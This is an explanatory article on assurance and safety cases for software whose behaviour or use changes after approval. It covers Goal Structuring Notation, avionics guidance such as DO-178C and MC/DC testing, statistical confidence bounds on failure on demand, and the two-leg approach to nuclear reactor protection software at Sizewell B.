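# Compositional assurance cases for adaptive software on tasks not yet evaluated

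## What an assurance case is, and three ways a task can be unevaluated

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers write assurance cases for reactors, aircraft, railways, oil platforms and medical devices, and usually call them safety cases when the claim is about safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces much of the practice to British industry. British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and offshore operators had to write them too after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The early nuclear cases were narratives about the design. In the late 1970s, Britain considered switching to an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, and the engineers working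 on its safety case had no good way to fit computers into such a narrative. They decided to require an explicit argument leading from the evidence to the safety goals.

Assurance cases covered software from the start, but that software did not change after review. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) describes the underlying premise that certification happens at design time, for a fixed system, and that engineers can anticipate and counter in advance everything the system will meet. Software that retrains, rearranges itself or takes on new work breaks that premise. Engineers disagree about whether an assurance case composed of separately argued parts can still cover such software.

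### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the software performs its intended function". Evidence consists of known facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, hazard logs and mathematical theorems. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

Some definitions also require the argument to be good. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC)'s *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), for example, requires it to be "reasoned and compelling". In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) remove such adjectives from a similar British definition, because a bad case is still a case. Their approach seems better, since a reviewer needs to be able to call something an assurance case before deciding whether it is a good one.

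An assurance argument written in prose tends to be hard to follow. Researchers in the 1990s had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the reasoning, and a group at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to show it in a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold strategies (the reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it), and circles point to evidence.

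In a simplified version of SCSC's own example, the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The context defines the control system and describes its operating role, which limits the claim to that system in that role. The strategy is to argue about each identified hazard in turn, and here there are two, each with its own sub-claim. The first sub-claim is that the designers have eliminated hazard H1, supported by a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof about the design. The second is that hazard H2 has a probability below one in a million per year, supported by a fault tree analysis, which works out how failures of individual parts could combine to produce the hazard. An oval marked "A", attached to the strategy, states the assumption that the analysts have identified all the hazards.

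From the bottom up, the drawing shows the proof and the fault tree as sufficient support for the two sub-claims, and the two sub-claims as sufficient support for the top claim. The notation forbids loops, so no claim can support itself. The oval is an assumption, which the notation defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". It is the only part of the argument that covers hazards nobody thought of, and no evidence supports it.

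Drawing the argument does not make it true, as SCSC points out. Following the international standard for assurance cases, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), does not make it true either, because the standard fixes the terms and the top-level structure but sets no requirements on the quality of what goes into them. Most assurance arguments are inductive, meaning the premises strongly support the conclusion without proving it. Rushby wants every step from sub-claims to claim to be deductive, so that all the doubt lies in the steps from evidence to sub-claim, where reviewers can weigh it. He concedes that nobody knows yet whether this is feasible in practice. It would at least require the argument to state the assumption in the oval, since "safe against H1 and H2" does not entail "safe" unless the list of hazards is complete.

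### Standards that leave the argument unstated

Much certified software has no explicit assurance case. DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, sets out 71 objectives for the most critical programs, covering things like reviews, tests and traceability from requirements to code. A developer who meets them has produced the evidence, but the reasons it should be enough are not written down.

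Holloway and Graydon reconstructed DO-178C's implicit argument one criticality level at a time. They found the warrants (the reasons why particular premises support a particular conclusion) hard to identify. They also found that the whole argument depends on two things outside DO-178C, a separate safety process and the system requirements. DO-178C allows developers to use alternative methods but requires a rationale for them, and it has no explicit rationale of its own for developers to match. It now mentions an assurance case as one way to present the rationale for an alternative method.

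A serious defence of the older approach is that it works. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements for the software. A whole industry has also examined the guidance, whereas a custom-built case may be read only by its developers and one regulator, who are all prone to look for confirmation. He therefore recommends templates that the community has already scrutinised. But a track record is evidence about systems that resemble their predecessors, so the less a new system resembles them, the more explicit argument it needs.

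### How software changes after approval

Adaptive software is software whose behaviour changes after approval. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), another study for the FAA, defines an adaptive system more narrowly, as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback when the system or its surroundings change. According to the study, adaptation is a problem because safety assurance depends on engineers being able to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. How much of this they can still do depends on what changes and when.

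Reconfiguration rearranges parts that already exist. For example, an aircraft's operating system may read a file that sets how many partitions to create, what software to load into each and which partitions can communicate. Rushby says these files can be up to 50,000 lines long. Testing is awkward because there are many possible arrangements and an aircraft may configure itself only once, at installation. But engineers can write requirements that every valid arrangement must meet, and check an arrangement against them before it runs.

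Periodic retraining changes the model itself, offline. Each round in effect produces a new system, and the developer has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. In its certification questions, AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, asked when a model needs retraining and how much it needs, for instance after engineers change the sensors or the network's structure.

A system that learns in operation changes while it is working. For example, a flight controller might retune itself after damage to a wing. Nobody has tested the version now flying the aircraft, because it did not exist before take-off. Wilkinson and colleagues reported in 2016 that civil aviation had not used such systems. According to The Air Current, a trade publication, the first efforts to approve machine learning in aviation concentrate instead on "frozen" models, which stop learning once they are installed.

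Freezing a model does not keep its assurance case valid if people can use the model for new kinds of work. Suppose an airline gets approval for a general-purpose language model to summarise maintenance logs, and mechanics start asking it to propose repairs. The model's parameters are unchanged, but the context box next to the top claim no longer describes how the model is used. Calling this "adaptive" stretches the word, but it undermines the case in the same way as a change to the software would, because the evidence is about summarising logs, not proposing repairs.

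### Demands, task mixes and oracles

In reliability engineering, a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. The task mix, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, lists the kinds of demand and how often each occurs. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its task mix. Rushby gives 10⁻⁴, one failure in 10,000 demands, as a standard target for a reactor's primary protection system. Tests give only a confidence bound on the pfd, which is the highest value that the results do not rule out at a stated confidence, such as 99%.

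The pfd is a property of the software and the task mix together. If kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the demands and the system fails on a fraction *fᵢ* of them, then

pfd = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

Suppose a program fails on one in 10,000 routine demands and one in 100 awkward ones. If awkward demands are 1% of the mix, the pfd is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002. If they grow to half of the mix, the pfd rises 25-fold to about 0.005, even though the program hasn't changed.

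All of this assumes that somebody can recognise a failure. The oracle is whatever decides whether a test output is right. It may be a rule, a checking program or a person.

### Untested, unforeseen, or impossible to judge

"Not yet evaluated" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

An untested task is a kind of task that the engineers know about but have not tested. Rushby describes an argument that a system is safe because it is safe in each of its modes: on the ground, in the air, and in transition between the two. Suppose the testers cover ground and air but run out of money before transition. Because they know which mode is missing, they can look up how often aircraft take off and land, and write down the correct behaviour. Then they can run the tests, or argue that transition is similar enough to the tested modes for the results to carry over. In terms of the sum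 above, they know *p* for the missing mode and lack only *f*.

An unforeseen task is one that nobody listed when the case was written. For example, a mechanic might upload a photograph of a cracked bracket to the model that summarises maintenance logs and ask whether the aircraft can fly. If no one thought of that request, the sum has no term for it, which amounts to setting its frequency to zero. The calculated pfd is then the same however well or badly the model judges photographs. More tests on logs would tighten the bound for logs but would not bound the failure rate on photographs. The argument over aircraft modes similarly needs the assumption that there are no other modes. Other evidence could help, such as proof that a filter rejects everything except logs, or records of what mechanics actually ask for. A model that does well across a wide enough spread of listed tasks may also do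 tolerably on unlisted ones, but that is a claim about how listed tasks relate to unlisted ones, and test scores on the listed tasks do not establish it by themselves.

A task can also be unevaluated because the evaluators cannot judge its output, even if it is on the list, common, and run thousands of times in testing. Wilkinson and colleagues mention research, supported by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, on a neural network to recognise and diagnose abnormal, safety-critical events in air traffic. Suppose that experienced controllers, looking at the same traffic, disagree about whether an event was abnormal. The testers can replay as many hours of traffic as they like and log every output. They know *p* and have enough runs to estimate *f*, but they have no reliable way to count the failures. More testing would fix the problem of the untested mode, but it doesn't help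 here because nobody can reliably judge the additional outputs.

Rushby reports a finding by Littlewood and Wright that, given some prior beliefs, a longer run of failure-free tests may even lower confidence in the oracle instead of raising confidence in the system. Suppose, for illustration, that a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in ten. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the oracle is defective and passes everything, and that otherwise it catches every failure. The program then passes 50 tests in a row. A defective oracle would always report this result, so the probability that the oracle is defective rises from 10% to about 18%. The probability that the program is faulty falls from 50% to a little over 9%, but even a million more passes would not bring it below 9%, because a faulty program checked by a defective oracle would also pass every test.

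Engineers have responded to these problems in four main ways. Aviation and nuclear regulators have mostly approved only fixed systems for work described in advance. Advocates of modular arguments split the case into self-contained parts joined by contracts, which record what each part guarantees and what it needs from the others. They hope this lets one part change without invalidating the rest. Statisticians try to calculate how much evidence test results from one mix of tasks provide about another. The fourth approach moves part of certification into operation, where software checks the system as it runs. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, for example, proposes deriving these run-time monitors from the safety case itself. Some people combine approaches, as Rushby did in 2007 when he argued for both separately certified components and run-time checks.

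## Avionics: evidence in layers for one fixed aircraft configuration

The FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers. Rushby notes that it has no provision for certifying software apart from the particular airplane that carries it. The FAA therefore approves an autopilot as part of an aircraft type, along with the computer it runs on and the sensors it reads. The evidence still comes in layers, because industry committees have written separate guidance for aircraft, systems, software, hardware and shared computers.

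Suppose an airliner's autopilot holds whatever altitude the pilots select. One of the worst things it could do is push the nose down hard near the ground. Each layer of evidence covers a different part of that danger.

### From the aircraft down to the shared computer

The top layer is the aircraft. The governing US rule, section 25.1309, is less than a page long, and Rushby notes that the regulations don't mention software. The rule requires failures with very bad consequences to be very rare. It also forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, meaning that it could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Manufacturers show compliance with a system safety assessment, which the FAA defines in the Federal Register (2024) as a structured process for identifying risks in the design of aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. The FAA's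 *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes acceptable ways to comply, though manufacturers may propose others.

ARP4761A is the industry's guide to the safety assessment. Analysts list how the aircraft's functions could fail, derive safety requirements, and later check the finished aircraft against them, according to a press release from the consultancy AFuzion on Nordot. For the autopilot, they might list "steep descent near the ground" and classify it as catastrophic. The claim at this layer is that every such failure condition is rare enough for its severity. The claim depends on the analysts having thought of the failures and on airlines flying the aircraft as the analysts assumed.

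At the system layer, engineers following ARP4754B turn the hazards into system requirements. For example, they might limit how steeply the autopilot can pitch the aircraft and require the autopilot to disconnect when its altitude sources fail. They also assign each part a criticality level. The claim is that a system that meets its requirements will control the hazards, and the evidence is reviews, fault trees and tests of the assembled system. This layer takes the hazard list and the severities from the layer above. DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B* reports that revision B added an analysis of cascading effects, in which one system's failure spreads to others, and put more emphasis on unintended behaviour.

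DO-178C covers the software. Programmers expand the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into a detailed design and code. The claim is that the finished program correctly implements the system requirements. The evidence includes reviews, test results and records that trace each requirement into the code. The layer above covers the safety of the system requirements. If those requirements allow a 6,000-feet-per-minute descent near the ground, a program that commands one is still correct. Several critics whom Rushby cites therefore call the previous edition, DO-178B, a standard for correct software and not for safe systems.

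DO-254 does a similar job for electronic hardware, such as a custom chip in the autopilot. The claim is that the chip performs its intended function, and the evidence is again a trail of requirements, design records and verification results. The chip's designers get their requirements and criticality level from the system engineers. RTCA, the US body that publishes DO-178C and DO-254, lists a new edition, DO-254A, as work in progress in its *FAA PMC Report* (2026), alongside a matching FAA circular.

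On many aircraft, the autopilot shares a computer with other programs, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. DO-297 covers this layer. The claim is that the computer gives each program the memory, processor time and communication it needs, and that partitioning keeps programs from interfering with one another. Engineers test and analyse the computer, then each program on it, then all the programs together. They rely on suppliers to state their programs' needs and criticality correctly. Partitioning would stop a faulty air-data program from overwriting the autopilot's memory, but the system engineers have to deal with the risk of the autopilot acting on a wrong airspeed, which partitioning would not prevent.

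These layers are less separate than they look in the documents. Rushby worked on a project that studied a change to the Space Shuttle's software for choosing which three thrusters to fire. The engineers had reconstructed the system requirements from simulation code, which contained three nested loops. Many months into the review, they discovered that the Shuttle's old computers could not run these loops in the few milliseconds available. The software team could not write a faster method into its own requirements, because the system requirements specified the loops. Rushby proposes that the software argument import one narrow claim about the computer, such as how often a task runs and for how long. The team would then need to revisit the argument only if that claim changed, not after every change to the computer.

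### Levels A to E, and what the tests have to cover

A program's level depends on the worst failure it could contribute to. The counts below come from DO-178B, which RTCA issued in December 1992. DO-178C, issued in 2011, made few substantive changes to the text and raised the Level A total from 66 objectives to 71.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must exercise in the code |
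|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Every decision, both true and false |
| C | Major | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage requirement |

Level A adds only modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to the objectives of Level B. It also requires people independent of the developers to carry out more of the checks.

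Suppose the autopilot should disconnect if the pilot presses a button, or if both altitude sensors have failed. The whole test is a decision, and the three yes-or-no facts inside it are conditions. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here, although there are eight possible combinations:

| Test | Button pressed | Sensor 1 failed | Sensor 2 failed | Disconnect |
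|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first sensor, tests 1 and 3 only in the second, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. If the programmer typed "or" where "and" belonged, a single failed sensor would disconnect the autopilot. At Level B, two tests could be enough, one with the button pressed and one without, both with healthy sensors. The faulty program would pass both of those tests but fail tests 2 and 3 in the table.

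MC/DC can't reveal a condition that everyone forgot. If the autopilot should also disconnect on a stall warning, but neither the requirements nor the code includes that condition, the same four tests still reach full coverage. Some certification experts told Rushby that the real benefit of MC/DC is better requirements. Testers derive their tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are extremely detailed.

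### Where one in a billion comes from

FAA guidance says that catastrophic failure conditions must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all airplanes of a type. The usual numerical target is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. Rushby reports a derivation from a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye, published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. That makes 100 conditions to share the budget:

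1 ÷ (10⁷ hours × 100 conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The figure is rough. A fleet that used up its budget exactly would have one expected catastrophe (100 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁷ = 1), which does not fit the description "not anticipated". A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need 10⁻¹⁰ by the same reasoning.

Even so, nobody can show by testing that a program meets the target. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT). To rule out rates above 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the testers need a run so long that a program failing at that rate would have at most a 1% chance of surviving it:

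e^(−λT) ≤ 0.01, so *T* ≥ 4.6 ÷ λ = 4.6 billion hours

That is about 525,000 years on one test rig, or 525 years on a thousand rigs, without a single failure. Service experience wouldn't be enough either. If the whole fleet flew 10⁷ hours over its service life without a failure, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still 460 times too high.

Rushby puts the practical limit of direct measurement at about 10⁻³ failures per hour, which by the same formula takes 4,600 hours, or a little over six months. For physical parts, engineers can get much further by combining historical failure data with accurate models. Mistakes in a program have no such history, because the program is new and its code doesn't wear out. The guidance therefore requires more evidence for more critical software, but doesn't derive a failure rate from it. According to Rushby, the implicit argument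 seems to be that more evidence is better.

### The case for approving only whole, fixed aircraft

The main reason for approving whole aircraft is that safety depends on how the parts act together in their physical setting. Rushby's example is the thrust reverser, which redirects a jet engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on the ground. The engine must not deliver more than idle thrust while the reverser's doors are unlatched, because the extra thrust could blow them off. The reverser's controller therefore needs to send the engine's controller a signal requesting idle thrust. Studying the two programs and the data they exchange would not reveal that need, because it arises from the physical interaction between the engine and the reverser, through the airflow and the doors.

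DO-297 and an FAA circular on reusable software components are partial exceptions, because both let a developer carry some evidence from one aircraft to another. But as Rushby explains in *Compositional Certification*, the initial certification always covers the whole system, and the authorities reserve the right to look inside every component.

Keeping the configuration fixed ensures that the evidence applies to the aircraft that passengers board. If an airline later wants the autopilot to fly steeper approaches, engineers can return to the hazard assessment and work down through the layers again. This process can handle new tasks as long as somebody identifies them before the aircraft performs them.

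This evidence is expensive to produce, though. Croxford and Sutton, in a paper reproduced in Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, explain that a small change in requirements usually means repeating a massive amount of verification. Good practice and regulators can require engineers to repeat it on all the software in the same configuration item, the unit they control and release together. A program that changed itself every night would need this repeat verification every day.

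The other part of the case is the good record of certified software. But the record Rushby cites excludes faulty requirements, which can cause fatal crashes. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software broadly met its requirements, which had it push the nose down repeatedly based on one sensor's reading. The record is therefore good evidence that the industry implements requirements correctly, but much weaker evidence that it writes safe ones. It also pools many different programs, so it supports the shared development process more than any particular program.

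### An argument nobody wrote down

Rushby shows what can go wrong when DO-178C leaves its argument unstated. He tries to supply the argument for one small section, which concerns the claim that the high-level software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. He splits this claim into two parts, that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements and that the software requirements contain nothing extra.

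One objective in the section, that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, covers the first half. Another is titled "HLR are traceable to SR", where HLR are the high-level software requirements and SR the system requirements. The title suggests that every software requirement must have a source in the system requirements, which would cover the second half. But the explanatory text describes tracing in the opposite direction, from the system requirements to the software requirements. Read literally, both objectives cover only the first half.

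Engineers do look for unintended functions in practice, and another part of DO-178C aims to provide confidence that there are none. So this is probably loose drafting rather than a flaw in aircraft safety, but Rushby noticed it only because he tried to write out the argument.

### Did Level A testing make the software better?

A more damaging objection is that the extra work at Level A may have no effect. Rushby cited a finding that static analysis, which examines code without running it, revealed significant numbers of anomalies in avionics software but no discernible difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. If that is right, MC/DC testing had no visible effect on the errors left in the code.

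The finding comes from German (2003), *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, a magazine article about the British defence ministry's checks on military avionics. German, who worked at the defence research company QinetiQ, gives no figures for either level. His only table lists anomalies per thousand lines of code by programming language, from 500 in the worst C program to four in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

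In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a mailing-list thread among safety engineers, Daniels (2019) says the data came from the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. Daniels led one of the teams that did the analysis, in about 1996, and rejects German's conclusion. He recalls that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The teams also counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. He analysed the worst C program himself and says its supplier had never developed safety-critical software before. A certification reviewer rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement.

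Praxis Critical Systems gives a different account, in which the company Aerosystems did the analysis after certification, found safety-critical errors in Level A code, and found no statistically significant difference between the levels. Praxis sold SPARK, so it had a reason to stress how much ordinary testing misses. The timing in Granville and Harrison (1998) fits Daniels's account somewhat better, because they were already describing lessons from the assessment while Britain was waiting for delivery of the aircraft. But certification could have come before delivery. Daniels also allows that some of the software may have completed verification, and Aerosystems analysed about half of it, so both accounts could be partly true.

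The comparison is too weak to show that Level A testing is useless. If most of the code had not been verified, the extra tests had no chance to remove defects from it. Even a sound comparison would have tested only MC/DC and the additional independence, because the two levels share their other 65 objectives. Rushby suggested that some suppliers may use the same process for both levels and just add tests for Level A. The episode does show how little published evidence there is on whether individual objectives work. Engineers were still citing and disputing the finding 16 years later, though it came from a magazine article that didn't include the relevant numbers.

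### Overarching Properties

The FAA has sponsored an attempt to state what all these objectives are for. It invited specialists from industry and government to reduce the existing objectives for systems, software and hardware to a small set. The result, published in 2019, was three Overarching Properties, which Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, set out in full:

- **Intent:** the written record of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want, including what the safety assessment and the regulations require.
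- **Correctness:** the system does what the record specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For the autopilot, Intent would cover the choice of a safe descent limit, and Correctness would cover whether the program keeps to it. Innocuity would cover leftovers such as dead code, which serves no purpose. German reported finding surprising amounts of dead code at both Level A and Level B. Developers choose their own evidence and argue that it establishes the three properties. Intent is the most useful addition because it brings the requirements into the same argument as the code, whereas DO-178C takes them as given.

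Judging those arguments has proved harder than stating the properties. The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for evaluators, then dropped them after case studies exposed deficiencies. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) replaced the criteria with a guide to building and assessing the arguments. A regulator who uses the guide still has to exercise judgement, whereas a DO-178C reviewer works through a list of objectives.

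The properties also have the main limits of the fixed-system approach. Stakeholders must know enough to express what they want, and the safety assessment itself is left to a separate process. "Foreseeable operating conditions" means all known normal and abnormal conditions, so Correctness doesn't extend to a task that nobody foresaw. Innocuity might still help with such a task if engineers could show that whatever the system does beyond its written purpose is harmless. Daw and Holloway describe a case study of a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The analysts established Innocuity but could not fully establish Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative.

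Overarching Properties are still mainly a subject of research. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) applies them to a machine-learning function at the highest criticality level, but the FAA's technical centre published it "in the interest of information exchange" and not as policy. Supplements continue to extend the established guidance. RTCA lists the next version of the FAA's airborne software circular alongside DO-395, a planned supplement to DO-178C on commercial and open-source software.

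## Nuclear instrumentation: process evidence, independent checks and statistical tests

A reactor protection system monitors temperature, pressure and other plant measurements, and its main job is to trip the reactor (shut it down) if any of them leaves its safe range. An autopilot works throughout a flight, but a protection system seldom has to act, so nuclear engineers can state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) instead of an hourly failure rate. A demand here is an event that requires a trip, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant. Testers can reach the pfd values required, since a few thousand simulated demands can support a pfd of 1 in 1,000, whereas nobody can test an aircraft program to one failure in a billion hours.

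### Several layers of protection

A pfd of 1 in 1,000 would be poor if the protection system were the reactor's only defence, but nuclear plants use defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection, so that an accident requires several to fail. The ordinary control system keeps the plant within its limits. If it doesn't, the primary protection system trips the reactor, and if that fails too, a secondary system should trip it.

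Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computer-based primary protection system. When an MP asked the government in 1989 about the safety of relying solely on computers there, the minister replied that the secondary system would not be computerised (Hansard, 1989). According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, the two systems together had to achieve a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷. Typically the primary would contribute 10⁻³ and the secondary 10⁻⁴. If a demand arose once a year, 10⁻⁷ would mean one unprotected demand in ten million years.

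Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems have no tendency to fail on the same demands. The Sizewell B justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show such independence for two complex computer systems. With current techniques, it also accepts no claim better than 10⁻⁴ for any single computer-based safety system, so a plant that needs higher reliability will usually need a hardware-based backup.

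Redundancy within each system doesn't remove the problem. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reported that common mode failures, in which one cause defeats several redundant parts at once, set the limit on the reliability claims, rather than random breakdowns. A software fault is an obvious candidate for such a cause, because identical programs given the same inputs will all fail together.

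### Production excellence and independent checks

The nuclear inspectorate would not consent to Sizewell B's software operating until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B* (1991), the inspectors wanted excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. ONR has since organised these demands into two "legs" and expects both to be sound.

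The first leg, production excellence, is evidence that the supplier worked to a high standard from the first specification to the commissioned system. The main standards are IEC 61513, which sets general requirements for nuclear instrumentation and control, and IEC 60880, which covers software for the most important safety functions. Compliance isn't mandatory, but the plant's operator has to justify each departure. The supplier also needs a quality management system and a test programme that checks every function. As part of that programme, people who worked on neither the specification nor the design check the finished system against the specification. After installation, the operator tests the full system on site for an extended period. ONR gives 12 months as an example for a reactor safety system of the highest class.

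Like the DO-178C process, this leg makes faults less likely but doesn't reveal how many remain in a particular program.

The second leg, independent confidence building, therefore starts with the finished product. A team independent of the supplier searches it for faults, preferably with methods the supplier did not use, and reviews the supplier's process and tests. For the highest class of system, ONR expects the team to analyse the source code. It also expects the machine code to be translated back into a form that can be compared with the specification, in case the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) introduced an error.

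EDF and AREVA's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-02* (2011) describes tools that British Energy built for such a check at Sizewell B. The analysts modelled the source code and the machine code in the input language of MALPAS, a code analysis tool, and used MALPAS to prove, fragment by fragment, that the two did the same thing. The proofs covered all the primary protection software except some less critical self-testing modules.

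The second leg also checks the first. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR expects the operator to correct them, re-examine the supplier's process, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. This is because the faults suggest that the process let others through. Operators may do extra work to make up for known gaps in the supplier's process, but they can't also count that work as an independent check. For example, if they run one code analysis tool to fill a gap, the independent team should use another.

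Deciding how far strength in one leg can offset weakness in the other takes judgement. *Nuclear regulations in transition*, by the safety consultancy Adelard, mentions an industry research project on this balance that Adelard is leading.

American practice differs mainly in how it treats numerical estimates of reliability. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has held that no available method quantifies the reliability of digital systems well enough for decisions based partly on calculated risk. Brookhaven National Laboratory developed a statistical testing method for the NRC and tried it on a test reactor's safety system, but this was research. American reviewers instead examine the development process and whether different equipment could keep the plant safe if the digital system failed.

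British practice is closer to this than the contrast suggests. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but tells inspectors to base their judgement of software mainly on non-statistical evidence. It also quotes IEC 61513's statement that software reliability is usually a qualitative measure. So a good test result can strengthen a British safety case but can't replace the rest of it.

### The bound from a failure-free run

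Suppose testers draw *N* demands at random from the task mix, and the system responds correctly to all of them. If its pfd is *q*, it had a probability of 1 − *q* of passing each test, and therefore (1 − *q*)^N of passing them all. The 99% bound follows by the same reasoning as for flight hours, with α = 0.01:

(1 − q)^N = α

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − q) = ln α. When *q* is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

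q ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ N

The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.605, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,605 tests without a failure. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the final version of Sizewell B's primary system was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The formula gives 4.605 ÷ 5,000, or 0.00092, just under the claimed 0.001.

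Each tenfold reduction in the failure probability to be demonstrated takes ten times as many tests. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, ONR gives a figure of about 46,000 tests at 99% confidence. At 50% confidence, which analysts use for best estimates in a plant's overall risk model, ln 2 replaces ln 100 and about 7,000 tests are enough.

The 99% means that a system with a pfd above 1 in 1,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of passing, not that there is a 99% chance that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. This matters if the system fails a test, because the developers then have to correct the software and start the count again. If they go through ten versions in this way, each with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 and given up to 4,605 tests, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. ONR's rule that operators must re-examine the production process after significant findings gives some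 protection against testing until a version passes.

### Five assumptions behind the number

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, attaches five assumptions to the calculation for systems that seldom face a demand:

1. The test demands have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
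3. There is an adequate way of detecting any failure.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. No test fails.

The last two are easy to check by counting, but the first takes most of the work. Engineers have to list the events that could require a trip, estimate how often each occurs, and simulate how each one changes the temperatures, pressures and flows that the system reads. If pump failures make up 30% of real demands, they should make up about 30% of the tests. If the plant's actual mix differs, the bound needs the kind of correction that Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

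Even when random tests perfectly match the demands seen in operation, they leave rare events almost untested. If an event accounts for one demand in 10,000, a set of 5,000 random tests would probably not include it. The system could fail on that event every time and still have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) well below 1 in 1,000, since those failures would add only 0.0001. A pfd gives every failure the same weight, but the rare event could have the worst consequences. Engineers therefore need tests and analysis aimed at that event as well as the random sample.

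The second assumption holds fairly well for a protection system, because operators reset it after a trip and the software restarts from the same state. Testers still have to make sure that nothing carries over from the previous test. Digital filters, for example, smooth a signal by retaining recent values, so EDF and AREVA planned to work out how long the system needed to settle between tests. Software that learned from each demand would violate the assumption, because every test would change the program.

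The third assumption is unusually easy to meet for a reactor trip. Every simulated event in the test set should trip the reactor, so the correct response is known in advance and the oracle mainly has to check whether a trip occurred in time. The check is a little harder when events should also start equipment such as emergency cooling, and ONR warns that building an oracle can be a challenge. But this is still far easier than judging abnormal events in air traffic.

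Because every test calls for a trip, the simple oracle would pass a system that tripped far too readily. The pfd doesn't measure unnecessary trips, so engineers have to assess them separately. ONR treats such spurious actions as possible starting points for an accident.

Changing the software also ends the run of tests on which the bound depends. ONR's guidance on operation reflects this by allowing plant staff to load only an approved program, and only as a whole. Staff may reconfigure the software in a limited way, by adjusting settings such as the temperature at which the reactor trips, but only within a range that the safety case already supports.

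### A bound for the whole from tests of its parts

Testing the complete system is often impractical because its parts may not all be available at the same time. At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, testers had access to the hardware for only one component. Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 paper shows how to calculate a bound for the whole system from separate tests of the parts.

Suppose three parts with different software vote on whether to trip the reactor, and two votes are enough. The system fails if any two of them fail on the same demand. Reliability engineers call such a combination a minimal cut set: a set of parts whose joint failure defeats the system, with no part to spare. There are three here, consisting of parts 1 and 2, parts 1 and 3, and parts 2 and 3. For each cut set, add up the failure-free tests on its members. If *Nmin* is the smallest of these totals, then

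pfd ≤ ln(1/α) ÷ Nmin

For a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, every pair of parts needs a total of about 4,605 tests. This requires at least about 2,303 tests on each part, or 6,909 altogether, which is 50% more than testing the whole system would take.

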